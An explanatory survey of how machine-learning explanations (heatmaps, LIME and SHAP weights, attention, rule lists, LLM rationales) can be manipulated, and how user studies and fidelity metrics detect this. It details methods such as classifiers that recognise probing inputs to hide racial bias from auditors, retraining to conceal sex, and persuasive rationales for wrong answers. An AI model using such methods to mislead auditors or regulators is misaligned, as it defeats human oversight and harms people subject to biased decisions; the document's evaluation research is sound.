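# User studies and automatic metrics for judging manipulated machine explanations

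## What machine explanations are and how they can be manipulated

In artificial intelligence, an explanation is anything that a person receives as the reason for a system's output, such as a coloured map over an image, a list of weights, a set of rules, or a paragraph of prose. A large model turns its input into an output through thousands or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can simply read a reason from them. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain an output after the fact, and these explanations are called post-hoc. Doctors and judges may consult them before acting on an output, developers use them to find faults, and regulators use them to look for discrimination.

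Whether an explanation should be trusted depends partly on who supplies it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a company and doctors working together on a skin-cancer tool, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining to an applicant why it refused a loan. The applicant may want to contest the refusal, and the bank would prefer that nobody could, so it has a motive to supply a manipulated explanation. A manipulated explanation is one that someone has deliberately altered, either directly or by altering the input or the model, to change what people conclude from it.

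### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on home loans. Each applicant's file holds a table of facts (income, debts, years in work, sex), a covering letter and a photograph of the house. The model marks women down for being women, which is illegal.

A heatmap colours a photograph according to how much each region contributed to the output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to make heatmaps for networks that pass an image through successive layers of pattern detectors. The method measures how strongly the score for a given class responds to each detector in the last of these layers. It then adds up the detectors' activity maps, weighted by those responses, and keeps only the positive part of the sum. The resulting heatmap is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in two well-known networks, so it could show that a roof mattered but not which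 tile.

For the table of facts, the usual tools are LIME and SHAP, which produce weights called local because they concern one applicant. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the real file counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses a rule from game theory that sets each feature's share to its average effect on the prediction over every order in which the features could be revealed. The shares and the average score add up exactly to the applicant's score, so f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, where f(x) is the applicant's score, φ₀ is the average score and the other terms are the shares of the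 M features. Heatmaps and local weights are both feature attributions, which score each part of the input for its influence on the output.

Attention highlights are used to explain models that process text. Many language models compute attention weights, numbers that set how much each word contributes to the processing of the others. A display can shade the applicant's letter by these weights, with "redundancy" dark and "since" pale. A large weight shows where the model drew information from, but that information did not necessarily determine the output.

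A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules with a default at the end. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. For example, a list for loan applications might refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income, then grant a loan to anyone who has worked for five years, and refuse everyone else. A single list can represent the whole model for all applicants.

Written rationales are the newest kind of machine explanation. A large language model gives an answer along with a paragraph of fluent reasons. It generates those reasons the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that they are the ones that produced the answer.

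### What the attacker changes

Most research on attacking AI systems has targeted the output. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes an ordinary adversarial example as an input with a change too small for people to notice that makes the model predict a different class. A few altered pixels in the house photograph would turn a refusal into an approval. Attacks on explanations change the explanation but leave the output the same, or nearly so, and someone who checks only outputs will find nothing wrong. Vadillo and colleagues also describe attacks that change both at once, but the two effects need to be measured separately.

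| What the attacker changes | What stays the same | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| The input | The model, and its output for this case | Faint noise in the photograph moves the heatmap from a cracked wall to the sky |
| The model | Its outputs for real applicants, or most of them | The bank retrains the model so that sex no longer appears among the weights |
| The choice of explanation | The model, the input and the output | The bank generates hundreds of rule lists and shows one that leaves out sex |
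| The wording of a rationale | The model, the input and the displayed answer | Someone rewrites the defence of a mistaken refusal in the style of a credit expert |

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gave the first demonstration that changing the input can manipulate an explanation. The procedure limits how much each pixel can change and takes up to 300 small steps, each chosen to disturb the heatmap as much as possible. It then keeps the image with the most disturbed heatmap among those that still have the original label. The researchers tested it on 512 photographs that the network had classified correctly. In one case the highlighted region moved from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, but the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. Random noise also disturbed the heatmaps substantially. With a change of 8 units per pixel,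 the original and noisy images shared on average fewer than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, so a disturbed heatmap is weak evidence of an attack.

Two years later Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can go further and choose the new heatmap. Their method adjusts the altered image x′ to make this quantity small:

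‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here x is the original image, h gives the heatmap, hᵗ is the heatmap the attacker wants, g gives the network's output, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, and the second keeps the output from changing. In tests on six explanation methods, with 100 images for each, no classification changed, and the outputs typically moved by about a thousandth. One target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". The geometry in the title refers to the surface formed by all inputs that share one output. The gradient, on which many heatmaps depend, is perpendicular to this surface. In deep networks the surface bends sharply, so a small move along it changes the gradient's direction greatly while the output stays constant.

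An attacker can retrain a model to manipulate its explanations, which avoids having to alter each new input. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) gave the first demonstration, adding a penalty on unwanted explanations to the usual training objective. Its motivating example was a network that predicts income. Before retraining, the attributions put heavy weight on race and sex; afterwards that weight was gone and accuracy was essentially the same. Heo and colleagues present this as hiding a bias that remains in the model. That is likely, although equal accuracy alone does not prove that the network still used race and sex. For image networks, retraining reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. The effect held across the validation images and sometimes carried over to explanation methods that the retraining had not targeted.

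Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, removed that doubt by building the bias in themselves. They used data on 6,172 defendants in Florida and a classifier, f, that decided by race alone. Both LIME and the version of SHAP that they tested probe a model with altered copies of a case, and the altered copies often look unlike any real person. A second classifier can learn to spot them. Slack and colleagues combined the parts like this:

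e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where ψ decides by an invented column that has nothing to do with race. Real defendants get the racist decision and the explanation method mostly sees the harmless one. In one LIME explanation the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0.0 while the invented column went from 0.0 to 0.42, and that column took first place for every defendant in the test set. SHAP was harder to fool. The attack displaced race from the top for 84% of defendants, and the disguised model agreed with the original on 91% of them, so the concealment also changed some decisions.

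Making an unfair model look fair in this way is commonly called *fairwashing*, and *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect it to work. A model's outputs on realistic data don't determine its slopes in directions that lead away from that data. Whoever trains the model can set those slopes and so control any explanation that depends on them. *SHLIME* (2025) still starts from the same scenario, in which a biased classifier for parole, bail or credit has to get past a regulator.

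Someone can manipulate an explanation without changing the input or the model by choosing a favourable one from many candidates. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) took a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year and wrote a program that produced 50 rule lists approximating it at each of twelve settings. They measured unfairness as the gap between men and women in the share of favourable predictions. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, they picked the one that matched the model best. It agreed with the model on 90.8% of cases and had a gap of 0.058, compared with the model's 0.13. On criminal records, the best list agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time, so a good match is not always available.

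A bank could get a similar effect with standard software. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one person and one model and got four different explanations. SHAP gave the first feature a large share, while another method ranked the ninth highest. They also counted counterfactual explanations, such as "with 10,000 euros more income you would have received the loan", and found more than 100 for each person in a German credit dataset. A bank that knows the alternatives can manipulate by showing the convenient one, which is very hard to prove because every explanation is the real output of some method.

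In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) study an attacker who wants people to accept a wrong answer and controls only how the accompanying explanation argues for it. They vary the form of reasoning, the kind of evidence, the tone and the layout. The same mistaken investment advice might come with an analogy or step-by-step reasoning, with or without citations and statistics, and in a neutral or flattering tone. They list malicious prompts, tampering with training, and software that rewrites the model's text before it reaches the screen as routes of attack.

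### Fidelity, stability and plausibility

People judge explanations by at least three standards, but they don't name them consistently. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions in use and found that researchers call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity.

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what the model does. Aïvodji and colleagues measure it by counting how often the rule list and the model give the same output. Subhash and colleagues set a much stronger requirement, that the explanation capture the process by which the model reaches its decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can reproduce every output of a model and still omit the features the model uses, because other features carry the same information.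 Their example is a bail model that uses race and gender, paired with a set of rules that mentions neither. Similarly, if nearly all the women in the bank's files worked part-time and nearly all the men full-time, a rule list about working hours would match the loan model's outputs almost perfectly without mentioning sex.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input or the model changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation is valid for a case only if it stays roughly constant for similar cases. Stability matters in practice because people use the explanation of one case to decide what to do in the next. A woman who is told that her application was rejected because of her debts may pay some off and apply again. If the decisive factor is now her postcode, she has spent the money without improving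 her chances.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is true of the model. Vadillo and colleagues use a related idea, agreement between the model's explanation and the one a human would give. The two usually go together, but people can also be persuaded by a reason they would never have thought of.

An explanation can be true, stable or convincing without being the other two. Suppose a model decides by the last digit of the account number for applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and by income for everyone else. If an applicant at 40.1% is given "the last digit of your account number" as the reason, the explanation is true, but she will not believe it, and it would have been different at 39.9%. If a software fault prints "application date" as the reason for every decision, the explanation is stable, but it is false and convinces nobody.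 A chatbot might give a short work history as the reason for a decision, then high debts after the applicant corrects a typing error in her letter, when the model in fact used her sex. Both reasons sound plausible, but neither is true.

### From a changed explanation to a changed decision

A manipulated explanation causes harm in five steps, illustrated below with the retrained loan model and a regulator who has to approve it.

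1. The explanation changes: sex drops off the list of weights and years in work takes its place.
2. It becomes false of the model, which still uses sex.
3. The regulator fails to notice anything wrong.
4. The regulator's belief changes: the model now seems to ignore sex.
5. The decision changes, and the regulator approves a model that she would otherwise have rejected.

Manipulating an explanation does not always make it false, and even a false explanation may not change what people believe or decide. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that their altered heatmaps are correct, because the method measures how sensitive the network is at a given input and each new map is accurate for the changed input. A false explanation may look too odd to be believed. Slack and colleagues moved the weight from race to an invented column with no meaning, and a regulator who saw that column at the top of the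 list might start asking questions. Someone who never trusted explanations will not change her beliefs because of one. A regulator who fully accepts the explanation may still reject the model because the bank's own figures show that it refuses twice as many women as men.

Automatic measures are scores calculated without asking anyone about the explanation. They can address the first two links by comparing an explanation with its earlier version or with the model's behaviour. The other three links concern what a person notices, believes and does, which only a study with people can observe.

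Reworded rationales fit the chain less neatly. In the attack that Fan and colleagues describe, the text makes a good case for a wrong answer, so the falsehood that matters is as much about the world as about the model. Even a rationale that reports the model's actual reasons could lead people to accept a mistake. A fidelity score would not detect this, so the second link needs a separate check of whether the answer is right.

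## Establishing what the model really does and which harm to measure

Suppose the regulator reads the bank's list of weights, finds no mention of sex and approves the loan model. If the model actually marks women down, the explanation misled her, but she would behave the same way and give the same answers to a questionnaire if the explanation were accurate. A study that records only what people think of an explanation therefore cannot show that it misled them. The researcher also has to find out what the model does from a source other than the explanation.

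We can't tell what a model really does by asking whether its explanation looks sensible. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network trained to detect cancer on X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images, and because most of its patients have cancer, the network may learn to rely on the timestamp. A heatmap that highlights the tumour would then satisfy a radiologist but misrepresent what the network uses.

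### What counts as misleading

Lakkaraju and Bastani put this into symbols. Let B be the model and E an explanation of it. O(E) is 1 if the user trusts B after seeing E, and 0 otherwise. O*(B) is 1 if B deserves trust, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is misleading when

O(E) ≠ O*(B),

or in words, when the user's verdict given the explanation differs from the correct verdict on the model. An explanation that makes people reject a sound model is therefore misleading too.

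The definition of a misleading explanation does not include fidelity, since an explanation can match every output of a model and still leave out a forbidden feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani call such an explanation only "potentially misleading" until a user study confirms that it misleads people, because they assume that people judge a model by the features the explanation names.

Determining O*(B) is harder. Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote their bail model as nested if-then rules that a person could read. They randomly showed each of 41 law students either the real rules or one of three explanations, then asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it. Nearly all the students who saw the real rules said no, and their answer served as the correct verdict.

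One can object that this verdict mixes a fact, that the rules use race and gender, with a norm, that a bail model should not use them. Lakkaraju and Bastani took the norm from the same group of students, who had earlier marked which of 37 features a bail model should leave out. The students marked race and gender most often, by a wide margin, and the researchers built the model around those two features.

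Other features divide people much more. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) reports a survey in which a majority judged it unfair to use half of the inputs to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates criminal risk for American bail decisions. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found that left-leaning respondents rated eight such features less fair to use than right-leaning respondents did. In the loan study *I think this is fair* (2025), participants objected to some features as irrelevant to repayment but accepted others as long as the applicant could afford the loan. If a model relied on one of these disputed features, O*(B) could change with the politics of the sample even if the model stayed the same.

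I don't think the objection sinks the design, but it narrows the conclusion.

The students who saw an explanation came from the same group as those who saw the real rules. If informed students reject the model and those who saw the explanation accept it, the explanation has led people away from the judgement they would have made if informed, whether or not their norms are right. The design cannot show that the model is untrustworthy in any wider sense. To show that, researchers can ask participants separately about the fact ("does the model use gender?") and take the norm from an outside source such as a statute. In the loan example, the law already forbids marking women down.

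Being misled is also different from reasoning badly. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that a study can call people's decisions flawed only if a perfectly rational agent could have found the best decision from the same information, including the rule for scoring answers. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew such conclusions, only 10 met this standard. A manipulated explanation may remove the information a rational agent would need. A regulator who approves the model after reading a false list may have reasoned well, so her mistake is evidence of a problem with the explanation rather than with her reasoning.

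### Ways to obtain ground truth

A readable model that participants don't see gives the researcher the most complete knowledge, because the researcher can work out what the model does with any input. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) used a model with a single rule, which predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right for 93.7% of real candidates, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right for 94.8%.

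The model need not be that simple. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights of an image network by hand so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and names the most common colour. One of their networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, and they know which pixels matter to it. They warn that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to trained ones, so they treat an explanation method that fails on theirs as suspect on any network, but accept that a method that passes may still fail elsewhere. Similarly, a user study with a two-feature rule can show that people overlook blatant discrimination, but not how often they would overlook subtler discrimination in a trained network.

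**Removing a feature and measuring the loss of accuracy.** Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They first removed nine in ten of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons so that gender would help predict the label. Accuracy was 96.4% with the gender words and 93.8% when the researchers anonymised them. In a simpler task, where the pronouns alone determined the label, accuracy was 100% with the pronouns and at most 72.6% without them. On both tasks, models with manipulated attention highlights scored well above what was possible without gender words, so they must still have used those words.

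That comparison was missing for the income network of Heo and colleagues. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) provide it for a similar attack in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*. They retrained networks to make a sensitive feature look unimportant, then compared them with networks trained with that feature held constant. The manipulated networks were more accurate, which suggests that they still used the feature.

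A loss of accuracy shows that a model uses a feature somewhere, but not that the feature affected a particular decision. Pruthi and colleagues asked participants whether gender had influenced each individual prediction, which an average gap of 2.6 points cannot show. Swapping "she" for "he" in a biography and running the model again would test this directly. Unchanged accuracy is even weaker evidence because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a model may rely on one feature while a retrained model does equally well with another. If working hours reveal sex, the bank could delete sex from its files, retrain the model, and lose no accuracy, even though the original model used sex.

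In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a fault in a network by placing every bird in its training images against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The trained network gave 97% of empty backgrounds the label of the animal paired with them, so it had learned the false clue, though it may have learned the animals as well. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on this dataset can do well from the background alone, the animal alone or both, so a heatmap that highlights the bird is not necessarily wrong. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that a network with 100% training accuracy had learned the planted objects at the edge of the image and ignored those in the centre.

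Zhou and colleagues get round this by spoiling the labels first. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a cue, such as a watermark, that depends on the new label. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r).

Accuracy reliably above p* therefore proves that the model uses the cue. With r = 0.5, the original picture carries no information about the label, so a nearly perfect model must depend almost entirely on the cue. On 200 test images, the chance of guessing at least 95% of the labels correctly is below one in 10⁴⁰. The researchers trained 100 networks this way and kept the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy. The method suits tests of heatmaps better than studies with people, because half the labels look wrong to anyone who knows birds.

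A researcher can also plant the fault in the training data. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) trained one network on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them, and set the task of telling which network was which. The correct answer is certain, but it only identifies the training data, so researchers would need a separate test to show how that data affects the network's behavior.

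**Questions with known answers.** Fan and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and had a language model defend either the right answer or a wrong one. With the answer key, researchers can tell whether accepting an answer is a mistake without understanding how the model works, but they cannot tell whether an explanation accurately describes how the model works. The explanations in this study were never records of how a model reached an answer, because the researchers chose the answer and the model wrote a defence of it.

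### Which harm to measure

Researchers often report "trust" as the outcome, but the word covers several different harms, and each needs its own ground truth.

| Harm | What the study records | What the researcher must know |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a bad model | Whether the person would deploy or sell it | Whether the model as a whole is acceptable |
| Missing a forbidden feature | Whether the person thinks the model uses it | Whether the model does use it |
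| Accepting a wrong output | Whether the person goes along with it | The right answer in each case |
| Deciding unfairly | How the person's own decisions differ between groups | Each case's group, and a standard of fairness |
| Holding a false belief about the world | Answers to factual questions afterwards | The facts |

Lakkaraju and Bastani measured approval by asking about deployment. Adebayo and colleagues also measured approval, asking participants to act as quality testers at a company that sells image classifiers and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one for sale. Pruthi and colleagues measured whether people missed a forbidden feature. Fan and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in wrong answers from 1 to 7, which is close to measuring acceptance but doesn't record a decision. A false belief can outlast the decision. For example, someone may turn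 down bad investment advice and still remember the invented statistic that came with it.

A model can produce unfair results even if it doesn't use a forbidden feature. Dimanov and colleagues give an example with five people and a model that ignores age. The model approves both of the older people who deserve approval and refuses the one young person who does, so approval rates among the deserving are 100% for older people and 0% for young people, the largest gap possible. Someone who correctly reports that this model ignores age could still use it to make very unfair decisions.

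In the experiment by Correll and colleagues, one manipulation caused some harms without clearly causing others. They assigned 83 people to three groups, which all saw the same predictions from the bar-exam rule but different amounts of accompanying material. The fullest version added accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's scores and three similar past candidates. Everything in it was correct, but it showed the past candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model predicted that every Black man would fail.

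People who saw the fullest version accepted 89.3% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 75.3% in the other two arms. They also trusted the model more than those who saw the least material, and ratings of its fairness across race rose from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 7. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the arms, even though the rule used gender as much as race. The averages on those questions leaned the same way, and with fewer than 30 people in each arm, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Still, a researcher who had asked only about gender would have reported no detectable harm, despite the substantial increase in accepted errors.

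### A specification for the loan example

It is best to settle these choices before computing any score or recruiting anyone. The study also needs to limit what the attacker can change. Fan and colleagues let their attacker rewrite the explanation but not the question, the displayed answer or the available choices. The comparison should vary only the explanation. They compared wrong answers that had persuasive explanations with right answers that had valid ones, so a difference in trust could come from either the answer or the explanation.

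The specification below is for a study of the retrained loan model, with thresholds chosen for illustration.

| Item | Loan example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | The bank can retrain the model before the inspection, but cannot alter the software that computes the SHAP weights. |
| Permitted change | The bank may change the model's internal numbers as long as at least 98% of decisions on real applicants stay the same. |
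| Victim | Regulatory staff who approve lending models. They see the weights for 20 applicants and cannot query the model. |
| Ground truth | The researchers build the model. Both before and after retraining, changing only the sex entry reverses at least 5% of decisions on real files. The law forbids this, and the instructions tell the staff so. |
| Harm | The main harm is approving the model. The study separately records whether staff fail to notice that it uses sex. |
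| Comparison | Staff see, at random, the weights from before or after retraining, for the same applicants with the same decisions. A third group sees how often changing sex reverses a decision, and its verdicts show what informed staff would do. |

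## Measuring fidelity automatically

Researchers who know what the loan model does can calculate a fidelity score, which measures how accurately an explanation describes the model, without asking people for their opinions. If the explanation is a rule list, they can compare its predictions with the model's. A heatmap or a list of weights makes no predictions, so it needs a different kind of score.

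### Agreement with the model

For a rule list, the simplest score is its rate of agreement with the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani define the disagreement between an explanation E and a model B as

L(E, B) = the average of ℓ(E(x), B(x)) over realistic cases x,

where ℓ is 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they match. Fidelity is 1 − L(E, B). If the rule list and the loan model reach different decisions on 40 of 1,000 applicants, L is 0.04 and fidelity is 0.96.

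Their proof that an explanation with a fidelity of 1 can still mislead needs only two features. The permitted feature x₁ follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the forbidden feature x₂ always equals x₁. The model uses only the forbidden feature, and the explanation names only the permitted one:

B = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

E = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Because x₁ and x₂ are equal, the outputs match in every case, so L(E, B) = 0 and fidelity is perfect. A larger sample from the same population would not help, because the two features would still be equal in every case.

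If x₂ varies independently of x₁, both are positive a quarter of the time and both are negative a quarter of the time, so the explanation matches the model in half of all cases, no better than chance. Between these extremes, two normally distributed features with correlation ρ give an agreement of ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Agreement is 0.86 when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.95 when it is 0.99, so an imperfect stand-in can still score well.

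Lakkaraju and Bastani's second theorem gives a condition under which such explanations exist for less tidy models. They call a model or an explanation acceptable if it includes the features users want and leaves out the forbidden ones. If B is unacceptable, a potentially misleading explanation exists whenever

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊.

| Term | Meaning | Invented value for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
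| L(E, B) | Disagreement between the model and its best explanation of any kind | 2% |
| ε_R | Disagreement between the model and B₊, the acceptable model closest to it | 3% |
| ε_A | Extra disagreement with B₊ if its explanation must also be acceptable | 1% |
| ε₊ | The most disagreement that users will tolerate | 10% |

With these values the left side is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9%, which is below the limit. The proof relies on the fact that disagreements add up at worst. The best explanation of the loan model differs from the model on 2% of cases, and the model differs from B₊ on 3%, so that explanation differs from B₊ on at most 5%. The best explanation of B₊ does at least as well, and the best acceptable one differs from B₊ on at most 6%. Returning from B₊ to the original model costs another 3%, which is why ε_R counts twice. (The paper prints the two terms that define ε_A in reverse order, which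 would make it negative. The proof needs the acceptable explanation's disagreement minus the best explanation's.)

The most important term for an auditor is ε_R, which she can estimate by training a model without sex as an input and counting how often its decisions differ from the bank's. If they rarely differ, a high agreement score is almost no evidence about whether the bank's model uses sex. The inequality is a sufficient but not necessary condition, so a misleading explanation may exist even where it fails. The bail study with law students tested separately whether such explanations mislead people.

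### Tests that change the input

Subhash and colleagues point out that a list of feature weights does not by itself predict an output. Researchers therefore change the input and compare the model's response with what the weights imply.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two automatic fidelity tests for heatmaps. In the deletion test, a program blanks out pixels from the most to the least important and records the probability that the network still gives to its original class. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Lower is better, because removing the pixels the network relies on should make the probability drop early. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

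Suppose the loan model gives a house photograph a 0.90 probability of refusal, and a heatmap ranks four equal regions of the photograph in the order wall, roof, garden, sky. As the program blanks them out in that order, the probability falls to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The area under the curve, with straight lines between the points, is 0.30. With a manipulated heatmap that puts the sky first and the wall last, the probabilities after each step might be 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10, for an area of 0.68.

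The evaluator also has to choose what a blank region looks like. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant colour because a good network can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they preferred to start from a blurred canvas, because the network may classify an oval patch on a plain canvas as a balloon.

A more general score compares the size of each predicted change with the real one. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as

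INFD = the average of (I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²,

where φ is the list of weights, I is a change to the input x, and f is the model's score. I·φ multiplies each feature's change by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the predicted fall in the score. The square brackets hold the actual fall, and lower infidelity is better.

Suppose the refusal score is 2a + 6s, where a = 1 for a short work history and s = 1 for a woman. A woman with a short work history scores 8. The bank's explanation puts a weight of 8 on work history and 0 on sex. If the evaluator resets one entry to zero at a time, the score falls by 2 for work history and 6 for sex, but the explanation predicts falls of 8 and 0. Both errors have size 6, so infidelity is 36. If the evaluator only resets both entries together, the score falls by 8, as the explanation predicts. Infidelity is then 0, even though the explanation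 completely hides the effect of sex.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this weakness in tests of whether the weights add up to the total change in output, which SHAP and other methods that guarantee the sum pass trivially. Yeh and colleagues prove that the choice of input changes also determines which explanation scores best. Tiny changes to single features favour the gradient, resetting each feature in turn favours a method called occlusion, and a particular mix of feature subsets favours the game-theoretic shares that SHAP estimates.

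For text, *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer, introduced a pair of scores. With s as the probability of the model's original answer and R as the highlighted words, they are

comprehensiveness = s(whole text) − s(text without R)

sufficiency = s(whole text) − s(R alone).

Suppose an applicant's letter has a 0.90 probability of refusal, which falls to 0.30 without the highlighted words and to 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the second drop, 0.10, and despite its name, lower is better. Evaluators need both measures because a letter might, for example, mention redundancy twice. Highlighting only one mention could give excellent sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because the other mention keeps the probability high after the highlighted one is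 deleted.

Three of these scores can each rank a different explanation of the same output first. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four features that outputs 20 when all are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two features with the largest weights count as the explanation.

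| Weights on the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The third and fourth features explain much of the conflict. Removing either one barely changes the score, because the other makes up for it, but removing both lowers the score by 19. The infidelity calculation here changes only one feature at a time, so it does not measure the effect of removing both.

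Shanklin and colleagues argue that the two scores test different claims, so neither is a faulty version of the other, and that which claim matters depends on how the explanation is used. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed listing the factors with the largest game-theoretic shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly,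 the notice would not prompt her to check it.

A bank that can choose which fidelity score to use after seeing the results has a second opportunity to manipulate. In the loan specification, the relevant claim is that sex does not affect decisions. Changing the sex entry tests this claim far more directly than checking whether the weights add up.

### Checks that randomise the model's weights

The scores above judge particular explanations, but researchers can also test whether an explanation method responds to the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each layer, they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot describe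 that learning.

Simple gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back through the network, hardly changed. Its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed either. Their heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without a trained model. In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

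The result can depend on whether the comparison between the two heatmaps takes account of signs. Suppose an explanation gives three features the weights 5, −3 and 1, and randomising the model changes them to −4, 2 and −1. The rank correlation is 1 if signs are ignored, because the features keep the same order, but −1 if signs are included, because the order reverses. Adebayo and colleagues found a milder version of this with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible, although the correlation between the signed maps had dropped to about zero.

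These checks test a precondition of the second link. A method that fails them cannot provide evidence about what the model does, but passing is weak evidence for any one explanation. In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) note that a method can be sensitive to randomisation and still misdescribe the model. The checks also do little against a dishonest bank. If someone randomised the disguised model that Slack and colleagues built, its SHAP weights would probably change, so SHAP would pass even though its explanations of the original model hide the use of race.

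### Realistic data or altered inputs

An agreement score computed on real applicants cannot show whether the loan model uses sex or working hours, because the two features are correlated. An evaluator can separate them by altering applicants' files, but the altered files may be unlike any the model has seen. The model's behaviour on such files may have little to do with its decisions about real people, and a dishonest bank can control that behaviour.

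Slack and colleagues demonstrated this on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants as well as on the Florida defendants. Their model decided by gender alone for files that looked real, and by the size of the loan payments relative to income for files that looked altered. LIME ranked the payment feature as the top reason for 91% of applicants, and SHAP did so for 85%. The model disguised against LIME made the same decisions as the original on every held-out applicant, while the one disguised against SHAP matched the original on only 80% of them.

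The attack works better when the bank's detector spots altered files more accurately. On the Florida data, LIME became very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, passed about 0.8. The attack began to work on SHAP at about 0.45, but hiding race completely required a very accurate detector. An attack built for LIME did not work against SHAP, so trying a second explanation method can expose an attacker who prepared for only one.

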